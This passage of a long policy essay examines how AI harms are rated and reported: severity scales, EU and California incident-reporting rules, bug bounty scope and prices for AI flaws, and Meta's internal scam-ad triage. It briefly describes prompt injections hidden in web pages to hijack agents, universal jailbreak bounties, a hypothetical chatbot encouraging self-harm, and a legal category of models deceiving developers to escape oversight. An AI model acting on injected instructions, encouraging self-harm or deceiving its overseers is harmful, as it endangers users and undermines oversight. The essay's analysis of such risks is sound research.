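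An error of one or two points is large on this scale. Each of the middle levels for financial loss covers a hundredfold range, so a one-point error could mean rating a $100,000 loss as if it were $10 million. For physical harm, it could be the difference between an injury and a death. But the check compared the model with a human reader, and two human readers might also have disagreed. Without knowing how often human readers disagree, it is hard to tell how much of the 20 per cent is due to model error.

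There are reasons to expect people to disagree. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework from which the MIT scale descends. It separates tangible harms, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible ones, such as psychological harm or loss of trust. A third party can verify a broken arm afterwards, but cannot see any psychological harm a violent video does to a child. The child may cry, but could also be harmed without crying. Hoffmann and Frase say that reasonable people often disagree about what counts as intangible harm. They left severity to a later version of the framework.

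Two studies of social media asked ordinary people about severity. In one of them, *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021), Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 52 people over ten months and had them sort cards describing harmful content. They derived four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that make a harm more or less severe, including the intent behind the content, how vulnerable the victim is, how urgent the danger is and how many people the content reaches. The same post could therefore be trivial for one reader and serious for another, which supports Microsoft's remark about context. But a triager can assess each dimension separately, much as a CVSS analyst assesses access and user interaction.

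*Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online* (Jiang et al., 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, so the gaps at the top were much larger than those at the bottom. A triager who treats a 4 as twice as bad as a 2 would badly understate the difference. However, people in different countries disagreed considerably about which content was most severe. A company that uses one ranking in all eight countries will therefore apply some countries' views to the others.

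Both studies measured opinions about harm, and opinions can be wrong. People may rate shocking output as severe and a dull error that sends someone to hospital as minor. Shocking output also makes headlines, so a company that ranked failures by survey might end up ranking them roughly by how much they embarrass it. Surveys seem most useful for harms such as humiliation or hate speech, where the victims' experience is a large part of the damage. They are a poor way to estimate how many people a dosing error will injure.

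Security ratings are also inconsistent, which weakens the argument that this disagreement justifies leaving content failures unrated. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored common types of flaw inconsistently. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68 per cent changed their severity rating. Companies still use CVSS because a rough rating is better than none, and they can correct it when they learn more. A rough rating of harm seems useful for the same reasons, at least where people can count the injuries.

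### What the law counts as serious

A government can override a company's own scale by requiring it to report certain incidents. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. China's rule depends on whether the content is illegal, while the European and Californian rules depend largely on harm.

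Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a first report on an infrastructure disruption within two days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the remaining harms, which expressly include serious harm to mental health.

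A company thus has half as long to report the theft of its model as to report that the model contributed to someone's death. The deadlines reflect urgency, so they resemble a ranking of priority more than one of severity. A stolen model can spread while officials wait for the report, whereas reporting a death can't help the person who died, though it may help prevent another death.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher bar. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk that a single incident of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more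 than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The second and third are theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, if either injures or kills someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but falls below the Californian threshold. The same breach could well be reportable in Europe, but the European wording gives developers no measurable test for when harm to someone's health becomes "serious". European rules on technology failures in finance are more practical. Their triggers include an incident that affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or costs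 more than €100,000.

Gomez and colleagues also drew eight reporting criteria from existing laws and from fields such as public health, and applied them to ten real incidents to see which called for an international response. Five did, two merited an alert, and the other three were ruled out. The criteria worked well for a cyberattack by a state-sponsored group, which had a clear beginning, victim and role for the AI, but badly for psychological harm from chatbots.

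One difficulty was the unit of analysis. A single conversation rarely looks severe, and nobody can say whether the person would have come to harm without it. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of this. It isn't obvious how a law about single incidents would cover such a problem, because it has no clear start or end.

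The severity scale was the other difficulty. Gomez and colleagues rated severity from 1 to 5 within each category of harm, and a case had to reach 4 in at least one category to count as severe. Psychological harm from chatbots scored 3 in several categories but 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine the scores. The team still classed the case as one for international escalation, although it arguably fell short under the strict terms of their own rule. They seem to have relied on their own judgement to assess the combined harm.

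They suggest treating such problems as banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and doesn't raise the alarm over each case, but it investigates when losses exceed an agreed limit. An AI developer could likewise monitor how often its model's conversations show signs of psychological harm, and report an abnormal rise. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures on overlapping but different things. A limit based on past rates would also fail to flag a model that had always done a lot of harm.

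### One failure on three scales

Suppose a chatbot's safety training becomes less effective in very long conversations, and only then does it sometimes tell distressed users that hurting themselves is a reasonable idea. If it has two million such long conversations a month and does this in one in 10,000, that makes 200 conversations a month. If one in 100 of these users acts on the suggestion, two people injure themselves each month, or 24 a year, and we can suppose that one of the 24 dies.

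On Microsoft's scale, the failure belongs to the self-harm category and is probably in scope for investigation. It gets no severity rating, and would get none even if it were ten times as common. A zero-click prompt injection that let an attacker steal one user's messages from the same chatbot would be rated critical.

The rating on the MIT scale depends on which outcomes the rater includes. A conversation followed by no harm rates a 1 for physical harm. The 23 injuries rate a 2, whether the rater counts them individually or together. The death raises the rating to 3, and it would stay there until the number of deaths reached 100. A rater working from news stories might never learn of the injuries, and would then know of either one death or no harm at all.

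Under the EU's code of practice, the company would have ten days to report the death and fifteen to report any injury serious enough to qualify. It needn't have proved that the chatbot was to blame, since a reasonable suspicion is enough. But the clock starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, and the people best placed to tell it are a dead user's relatives, who would have to find the conversation first. In California the company would have nothing to report under SB 53, because encouraging self-harm isn't one of the listed types of catastrophe, however many people die. (The state regulates companion chatbots under a separate law, SB 243.)

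## What bug bounties accept and what they pay

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Its rules list which flaws are "in scope", meaning a report can earn money, and which are "out of scope". Some companies tie these rules to their severity scales. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, a flaw in the Copilot assistant can earn a reward only if Microsoft rates it critical, important or moderate. Microsoft does not rate the severity of content failures and excludes them from the programme. A researcher who gets Copilot to encourage self-harm can report it under the heading "AI derived harm", but won't normally earn anything.

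### The rules of 264 companies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 companies that build AI products handle reports from outsiders. The companies came from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner, which cover the large model developers and makers of chatbots, coding assistants and data science tools.

The researchers could find no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36 per cent. Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent published rules but offered no rewards, and the rest gave little more than an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI risks in their rules. Among companies that develop generative models, 48 per cent mentioned AI.

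A company with no rules on AI flaws may still accept reports about them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has no such rules, but it has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code of their choice. A researcher could not have known in advance that Cursor would do this.

Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies that mention AI put each kind of flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

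| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. Piao and colleagues think companies accept reports of it so consistently because their intellectual property is at risk, and a commercial motive does seem likely here. But no company excluded flaws that give an attacker access to data, such as another customer's files, and many of these flaws hurt customers at least as much as the company. (Piao and colleagues counted data leakage and information disclosure as separate categories, and two companies excluded each.) Security teams have long dealt with theft and unauthorised access, so professional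 habit may explain the top of the table as much as revenue does.

The numbers are small, with only one company accepting reports of hallucinations, so one more would double the count. The row for harmful or insecure output also combines content that hurts people with output that is insecure in the conventional sense, such as unsafe code that another program runs without checking. Some of the ten acceptances may therefore have little to do with harmful content.

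Some exclusions may not last. The bank Nubank describes its exclusion of language models as temporary, and Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and August 2025. Tripadvisor was the first company in the sample to mention AI in its rules, when it excluded AI in 2018. The software company Asana began accepting prompt injections in 2020, well before most people had used a chatbot built on a large language model. In 2024, some companies added rewards for reports of bias or misuse of generated content.

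Companies that accept AI flaws usually pay the same for them as for traditional flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices for both kinds, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No company paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a traditional one. The nine with higher prices for AI flaws often classed their AI products as core assets, which suggests that commercial importance can raise a price. These comparisons leave out the failures that companies exclude from their bounties.

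### How the rules compare with public incidents

Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving companies in their sample, to see whether the companies asked for reports of the failures that occur in practice. Content safety problems made up 41 per cent of the incidents, with discrimination and toxic content accounting for 26 per cent and misinformation for 15 per cent. Only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports about these problems.

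The gap is large, but the two percentages measure different things. The five per cent is about 13 of the 264 companies. The other 251 include 96 with no reporting channel at all and many more that have a channel but don't mention AI. The lack of a channel doesn't show that a company considers discrimination less important than data theft.

It would be more useful to know the rules of the companies whose products cause most of the incidents. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions in the incidents, and 26 per cent of mentions in those concerning misinformation. At the time, its rules described problems with the content of a model's answers as "strictly out of scope". Google appeared most often in discrimination cases, with 23 per cent. If these two companies widened their rules, the 5 per cent figure would hardly change, but many more of the reported failures would qualify.

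The database also relies heavily on news reports, so it probably contains too many failures that attract attention and too few that companies fix quietly. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model go wrong) together made up less than 10 per cent of the incidents, though theft may be undercounted because thieves have good reason to hide it.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least monitor toxic or false content through separate channels and share data with outside researchers, who could then study the harm. They don't conclude that companies should pay for reports of such content, and a company could follow their recommendation without deciding what each bad answer is worth.

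### Current rules and prices

Google launched a separate bounty for AI flaws in 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest reward before bonuses is for a "rogue action", an attack on one of Google's main products that changes a victim's account or data. Stealing a victim's data can earn $15,000. Google excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, in which a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Since an attacker could use a prompt injection to cause a rogue action, Google seems to pay for the damage to the victim rather than the technique.

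OpenAI runs separate public bounty programmes for security and safety. It raised its security rewards in November 2026, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI had already raised the top base reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025.

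The safety programme, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March, accepts problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't qualify as security flaws. SecurityWeek put its maximum reward at $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with clear steps to reduce them. OpenAI lists three areas:

- risks from AI agents, including attacks that hijack a user's agent, and agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale
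- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning
- ways around its controls on accounts, such as suspensions and bans on automated use

Although the programme has "safety" in its name, a good deal of this list protects OpenAI. The leaks mainly threaten the company's property. The account controls protect both the company and the public, because a fraudster who evades a ban can keep looking for victims. A hijacked agent mainly harms the person who relies on it.

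The safety programme excludes jailbreaks in general, and OpenAI lists rude language and easily searchable information among the results it won't pay for. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that offers a direct path to "user harm" and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who found the dosing error could try to use this exception, but would have to propose a specific repair for a fault spread through the model's training. Read literally, "user harm" also excludes harm to a pensioner cheated by a fraudster who used the model, though OpenAI may not have meant the term so narrowly.

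Anthropic limits its main bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. In its May 2026 policy, the company asks researchers to send problems with a model's behaviour to a separate email address. It has also run separate bounty programmes specifically for jailbreaks.

Microsoft's rewards for Copilot flaws run from $250 to $30,000. The highest go to attacks that let someone run their own code. Manipulating the model's answers earns at most $8,000, even when Microsoft rates the attack critical. Besides content failures, Microsoft normally excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to reveal the system prompt, and cases in which the model only appears to run code. Inexperienced researchers can mistake these last cases for real code execution because the model may produce a convincing list of files that don't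 exist.

### Average payments

Maximum rewards don't show what a typical report earns, but the totals for Google and Microsoft give a rough idea, although they don't separate safety reports from security reports. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. About 5 per cent of this, or $890,000, went to reports of AI flaws, according to heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. At an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo, researchers filed just over 70 reports and earned more than $400,000, or roughly $5,700 a report. A similar event for Google's cloud services paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each.

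Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That is about $7,900 a report, but it covers all of Microsoft's products. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI's safety programme was just opening then, so it had no comparable record.

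### Why companies exclude content failures

Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the flaws couldn't be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the flaws.

Some of these reasons depend on what a company counts as impact. Asana, for example, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Under such a rule, as on the general security scales, dangerous medical advice may not count at all, however much harm it does.

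#### No discrete fix

OpenAI told researchers that bounties are a poor fit for problems with a model's behaviour because the company can't fix them directly. This argument has some merit. If a researcher finds one phrasing that gets past a model's training, engineers can block it, but the researcher can return the next day with another. A company that paid for each version could spend a great deal without making the model much safer.

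But a company can pay for a report without having a complete repair ready. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features" to explain why they need protections against large-scale misuse instead of a simple fix. For example, an email service can't stop people from sending messages, but it can limit how many a new account sends in an hour. Piao and colleagues took their title from Google's description and cited it as a reason for exclusion, but Google accepts reports of these risks in the same programme.

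A difficult repair may also lower a failure's priority, but it doesn't lower its severity.

#### Poor reproducibility

Engineers reasonably ask for a failure they can reproduce, because otherwise they may be investigating a researcher's mistake and can't easily tell whether a repair has worked. OpenAI's safety programme requires an attack to work at least half the time if it uses outside text to hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information.

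Suppose an attacker hides instructions on popular web pages that AI agents visit five million times a month. If the agents obey once in every 1,000 visits, the attack hijacks 5,000 agents a month. Another attack works 60 per cent of the time, but agents visit its page only 1,000 times a month, so it hijacks 600. Only the second attack passes the 50 per cent test, although the first hijacks over eight times as many agents.

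The number of hijackings is the success rate multiplied by the number of visits, but the threshold is based only on the rate. An attacker who can try a trick on millions of people doesn't much care whether it works on any particular person.

Rare failures are hard to confirm by hand. An engineer who tests the 1-in-1,000 attack 20 times has a 98 per cent chance of seeing no failure. The engineer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. After a repair, it would take another 3,000 or so attempts without a failure to be reasonably confident that the failure had become rarer. A developer can automate these tests, but an outside researcher may have to pay for every attempt and might lose the account used for testing.

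*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the threshold as far too high for the same reason, that an unreliable attack can still do substantial damage. It also quotes OpenAI's rules, which allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is serious and the researcher can show that it wasn't a fluke. A researcher with a record of several thousand attempts might therefore get the rarer attack accepted, depending largely on how OpenAI's staff apply the exception.

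The threshold wouldn't apply to the dosing error, because no attacker causes it and OpenAI would judge it under other rules. But the error occurs in only one answer in 10,000, far below the threshold, so a triager who expected every serious failure to recur on demand would probably still dismiss it.

#### Effects limited to the user's own session

Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it. Microsoft applies similar reasoning when it excludes prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. This makes sense for security, because someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting them hasn't gained access to anyone else's messages.

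The argument is weaker for other kinds of harm because a model's output can be used outside the session. A fraudster can jailbreak a model in private, have it write scam letters, and mail them to a thousand pensioners. The user can also be the victim. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt themselves, that user may die even if the output never leaves the session.

#### Little added harm

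Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of its AI products that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that anyone could find online. This is a better argument about harm because it depends on what fixing the model would change. Refusing to repeat a paragraph from a public encyclopaedia would not stop a determined reader from finding it there.

But it can be taken too far. People could write fraudulent letters long before language models existed, but each letter took time. A model that writes 10,000 of them, each tailored to its recipient, may greatly increase the number of victims, even though a person could have written any one of the letters.

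Companies may also keep their rules narrow to limit the number of reports. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. That program covered ordinary software flaws, which reviewers can check against the code. A bounty for every false or offensive answer might attract far more reports, and judging many of them would be a matter of taste.

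### Evidence against a purely commercial reading

OpenAI runs a private bounty for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. A universal jailbreak is one method that consistently gets past a model's safeguards across a range of questions. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the reward for defeating its biological safety challenge from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). A company that cared only about its own losses would have little reason to pay for these failures, which mainly threaten strangers.

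That is more than six times the maximum reported for its public safety programme, and more than the $30,000 base reward that OpenAI later set for most critical security flaws in its core products. The people at risk from a biological weapon are mostly third parties, and their losses could exceed anything a company could pay. A company that considered only its liability would therefore spend too little on this risk, according to the economic argument about limited assets.

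Anthropic has made similar offers. It first announced rewards of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. In a later programme, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could enable misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2026, it invited researchers to submit jailbreaks that could help people use its Claude Fable 5 model for cyberattacks.

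These programmes also undermine the claim that jailbreaks are unsuitable for bounties, since they pay for at least some failures that can't be fixed by changing one line of code. OpenAI gives researchers a fixed challenge, so its staff can tell whether an attempt succeeded. A method that works on the whole challenge also reveals more about the safeguards than a single bad answer does.

Commercial motives could still play a part. If investigators traced a biological attack to ChatGPT, OpenAI might not survive the lawsuits and political reaction. A company may fear losing everything it has, even if it will never pay for most of the damage. The programme also requires researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which helps stop dangerous methods from spreading but also keeps the press from learning that a safeguard failed.

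Still, this evidence suggests that OpenAI cares about more than its immediate revenue. It is paying people to find reasons to restrict its own product in an area where few customers would complain about the risk. We can infer much less from it about how the company treats smaller, more common harms. A company might take the possibility of mass death very seriously for moral reasons and still neglect a dosing error that puts a few people in hospital each month.

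In 2023 Google's bug bounty excluded reports that its AI products had reproduced copyrighted material, and directed them to a separate channel. Copyright claims can be expensive, so this failure could have high commercial severity. Its exclusion suggests that companies may exclude failures that threaten their finances as well as those that don't.

### What a price can show

A bounty pays for information about a flaw, so its price depends on how hard that information is to get as well as on how much the company wants to fix the flaw. In 2026, for example, Google raised its top reward for attacks on the security chip in its phones from $1 million to $1.5 million while cutting standard rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

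AI tools have made it easier to produce detailed reports of little value. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as saying that AI also makes it much easier to identify the cause of a bug, suggest a repair and find similar bugs. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* notes that Google shifted its Android rewards towards flaws that affect users most and those that are hard for AI tools to find. A Chrome flaw that earns less than it did last year may be just as dangerous to users.

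The payout also depends on the quality of the report. Microsoft pays $30,000 for a high-quality report of a critical code injection in Copilot and $10,000 for a low-quality one. It pays $20,000 for a high-quality report of a less severe, "important" code injection, which is more than it pays for a low-quality report of a critical one. This may be reasonable, because an engineer can start work on a clear report immediately.

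Microsoft also does not consistently pay more for flaws that threaten its own property. It rates copying a confidential model by studying its answers as critical in severity, but the corresponding category in the Copilot bounty pays at most $8,000, while an ordinary disclosure of information can earn $12,000. This is only weak evidence against a commercial motive, because Copilot uses models from OpenAI, and Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in those models directly to OpenAI.

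A low price for a report can mean that the company would probably have learned of the failure anyway, even if fixing it is worth a lot. A company that counts only money would pay no more than the value of fixing the failure multiplied by the chance that it would otherwise have missed it. In the invented figures used earlier, fixing the embarrassing output was worth $4.51 million to the company. But if users post every embarrassing answer online, the company will almost certainly hear about it for free. If the chance of missing it is 1 in 1,000, the company should pay at most $4,510 for a report.

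The same company would offer nothing for a report of the diffuse harm to third parties, because fixing that failure would cost it $900,000. An outsider would see a small reward or none in both cases, even though the company urgently wants to fix one failure and would rather not fix the other. A large reward for a harm that falls mostly on third parties is more informative, because a company would offer it only if it saw some value in preventing the harm.

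A company can also exclude a type of flaw because it already knows about the problem and is working on a repair. Microsoft may refuse rewards for a type of flaw while it investigates a broad remedy. Anthropic warns in its May 2026 policy that it is already working on a general repair for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding tool, and will probably close many new reports about them as duplicates.

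Other excluded failures may go to staff whose work outsiders can't see. Piao and colleagues identified eight companies, including OpenAI at the time, that didn't accept AI issues in their bounty programs but took unpaid reports of them through another channel. The researchers couldn't see what happened to those reports, or how much the companies found through their own testing.

The rules probably affect discovery more directly. Researchers who need to earn a living will look for flaws that pay, so companies are likely to receive fewer careful reports about other flaws. Other organisations can fill part of the gap. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. A bounty can also include less dramatic failures if the company explains what it wants. The travel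 company Skyscanner, for example, gives researchers a sample query as a starting point for testing its AI for bias.

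## What internal records show about content-moderation triage

Bug bounty rules show which failures a company will pay outsiders to report, but not how its staff handle the reports. AI developers have released little about this handling. Social media companies have sorted harmful posts for many years, and leaks and lawsuits have exposed some of their reasoning.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about content. The board's 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* reports that Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even if 99 per cent of them had been correct, Meta would have made a million mistakes a day.

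Meta's published criteria for deciding which posts its human reviewers should see first are severity (how likely the post is to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it) and how likely the post is to break Meta's rules. Previously, reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were mild or clearly broke no rule.

None of the three criteria involves revenue. Severity and virality roughly match scale and scope, two of the United Nations' criteria, so a reviewer who followed them would rank posts roughly by societal harm. But a viral post is also more likely to reach a journalist, so Meta could remove it quickly either to limit harm or to protect its business. The third criterion depends on how Meta has written its rules, which mattered for scams.

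### Scam advertising at Meta

In November and December 2025, Reuters published several articles about internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams wrote over four years. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize and appear on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

Late in 2024, Meta estimated that about 10 per cent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. Meta estimated that scam ads with clear signs of fraud alone brought in about $7 billion a year.

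In 2022, Meta classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem that made for a bad user experience. It told staff to focus on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, because these scams might upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce engagement and revenue. A pensioner who loses $5,000 is harmed as much by an anonymous investment scheme as by a fake celebrity, but only the fake gives a celebrity reason to complain. Fake celebrities may also deceive more people, so harm could have partly justified the priority, but the reason staff recorded was commercial.

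Meta did not consistently protect even this commercial interest. By early 2023 it had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about misuse of their brands. It was also devoting much of its computing power to virtual reality and AI, and ordered safety staff to limit how much they used. Some scams may have continued because nobody was left to review them. Stone said Meta had since substantially increased the number of staff working on scam ads.

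#### Ignored reports

In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of these. Staff hoped to reduce the share to 75 per cent, which would still have left about 75,000 valid reports a week without a proper response.

These reports concerned messages, which bring in no advertising money, so Meta can't have neglected the reports to keep fraudsters' payments. It might have neglected them to save the cost of reviewing them.

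Such a delay can allow fraud to continue. In October 2024, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. After about a month, a former army officer who had once worked with her told her he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues had lost money by the time Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment on the case.

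Other scams fell outside Meta's rules. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff decided that only 23 per cent broke its rules. The rest, such as promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". About 112 of the 146 would therefore have scored low on Meta's third criterion, however much money they took.

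#### Thresholds for suspicious advertisers

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95 per cent or higher. If the systems rated 100 advertisers 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent, about 90 would be fraudsters and 10 would be honest businesses, and Meta would ban none of them. If Meta's only choices had been to ban an advertiser or do nothing, this threshold would make sense only if one wrongful ban was as bad as failing to ban 19 fraudsters.

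But Meta could also charge suspected fraudsters more in its advertising auctions. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make them less competitive, and that in tests they reduced scam reports and slightly lowered Meta's total ad revenue. The higher prices also meant that Meta earned more from each scam ad it still sold.

A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some of the biggest spenders collected more than 500 strikes and kept their accounts. Part of this gap could have an innocent explanation, since a company that runs a hundred times as many ads will attract more mistaken flags. But Meta could have allowed for that by counting flags per thousand ads, so a higher limit for those who spend more looks more like protection for lucrative customers.

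In February 2025, Meta staff recorded that the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not allowed to reduce the company's total revenue by more than 0.15 per cent, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. Revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake counted towards the limit. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, so even a team that made no mistakes could have removed only about 4 per cent of that income.

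Stone said that the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other plans give this some support, since the company aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, a much larger reduction than 0.15 per cent. But the manager in charge of the vetting treated the limit as real, telling colleagues to be cautious because "we have specific revenue guardrails".

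#### Fines and the cost of a repair

Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads. In November 2024, staff wrote that the $3.5 billion it earned every six months from the legally riskier ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. They added that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

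In the earlier formula for AI failures, the fines are part of the harm the company expects to bear (λH), and the advertising income is the revenue it would give up (G). With fines of $1 billion and advertising income of $7 billion a year, a company that counted only money would keep the ads unless it feared a large loss of reputation.

Meta also had a repair available, which was to verify the identity of every advertiser. Staff estimated that it could do this in any country within six weeks. Doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion, and Meta might lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue by blocking advertisers who remained unverified. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, as in Taiwan. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

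This is close to the strongest kind of evidence for a commercial motive, because Meta's staff knew about the harm, had a workable partial fix, and recorded the lost revenue as a reason for holding back.

By 2025, scams had the highest possible score in an internal Meta ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. That ranking measured danger to Meta, while the 2022 rating described a poor experience for users, so the higher score doesn't show that Meta had come to see scams as more harmful. One analysis put the possible cost of new liability rules in Europe and Britain at up to $9.3 billion. The threat to Meta had grown since 2022, but so had fraud itself.

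Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent over the 18 months to November 2025, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads that year. A fall of that size probably reflects some real improvement, but it is hard to know how much, because people may also stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do.

### The China team

Meta tried to reduce banned advertising from China, measured the result and then stopped the effort. Chinese businesses can't reach customers at home through Facebook, but they can advertise to people abroad, and in 2024 they spent more than $18 billion with Meta. The company calculated that 19 per cent of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

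A team dedicated to the problem cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause, which staff attributed to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. On annual sales of $18 billion, the share would be roughly $3.4 billion before the team's work, $1.6 billion after the cut and $2.9 billion by mid-2025.

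Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to increase their efforts against scams worldwide but had not ordered the team's closure. He later said that Meta stopped trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from other countries so that it could focus on the most serious risks to users everywhere. Moving staff to a more serious problem can be good triage, even if the problem they leave then gets worse.

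However, a shortage of staff doesn't explain everything Meta did. Meta lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies to "unlock" revenue, although keeping the freeze would have taken little work. It restored the freeze in late 2024, after finding that half of the ads from newly approved agencies broke its rules. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts that had special protection because they belonged to Meta's partner agencies. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners, a colleague said it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the figures in this document weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

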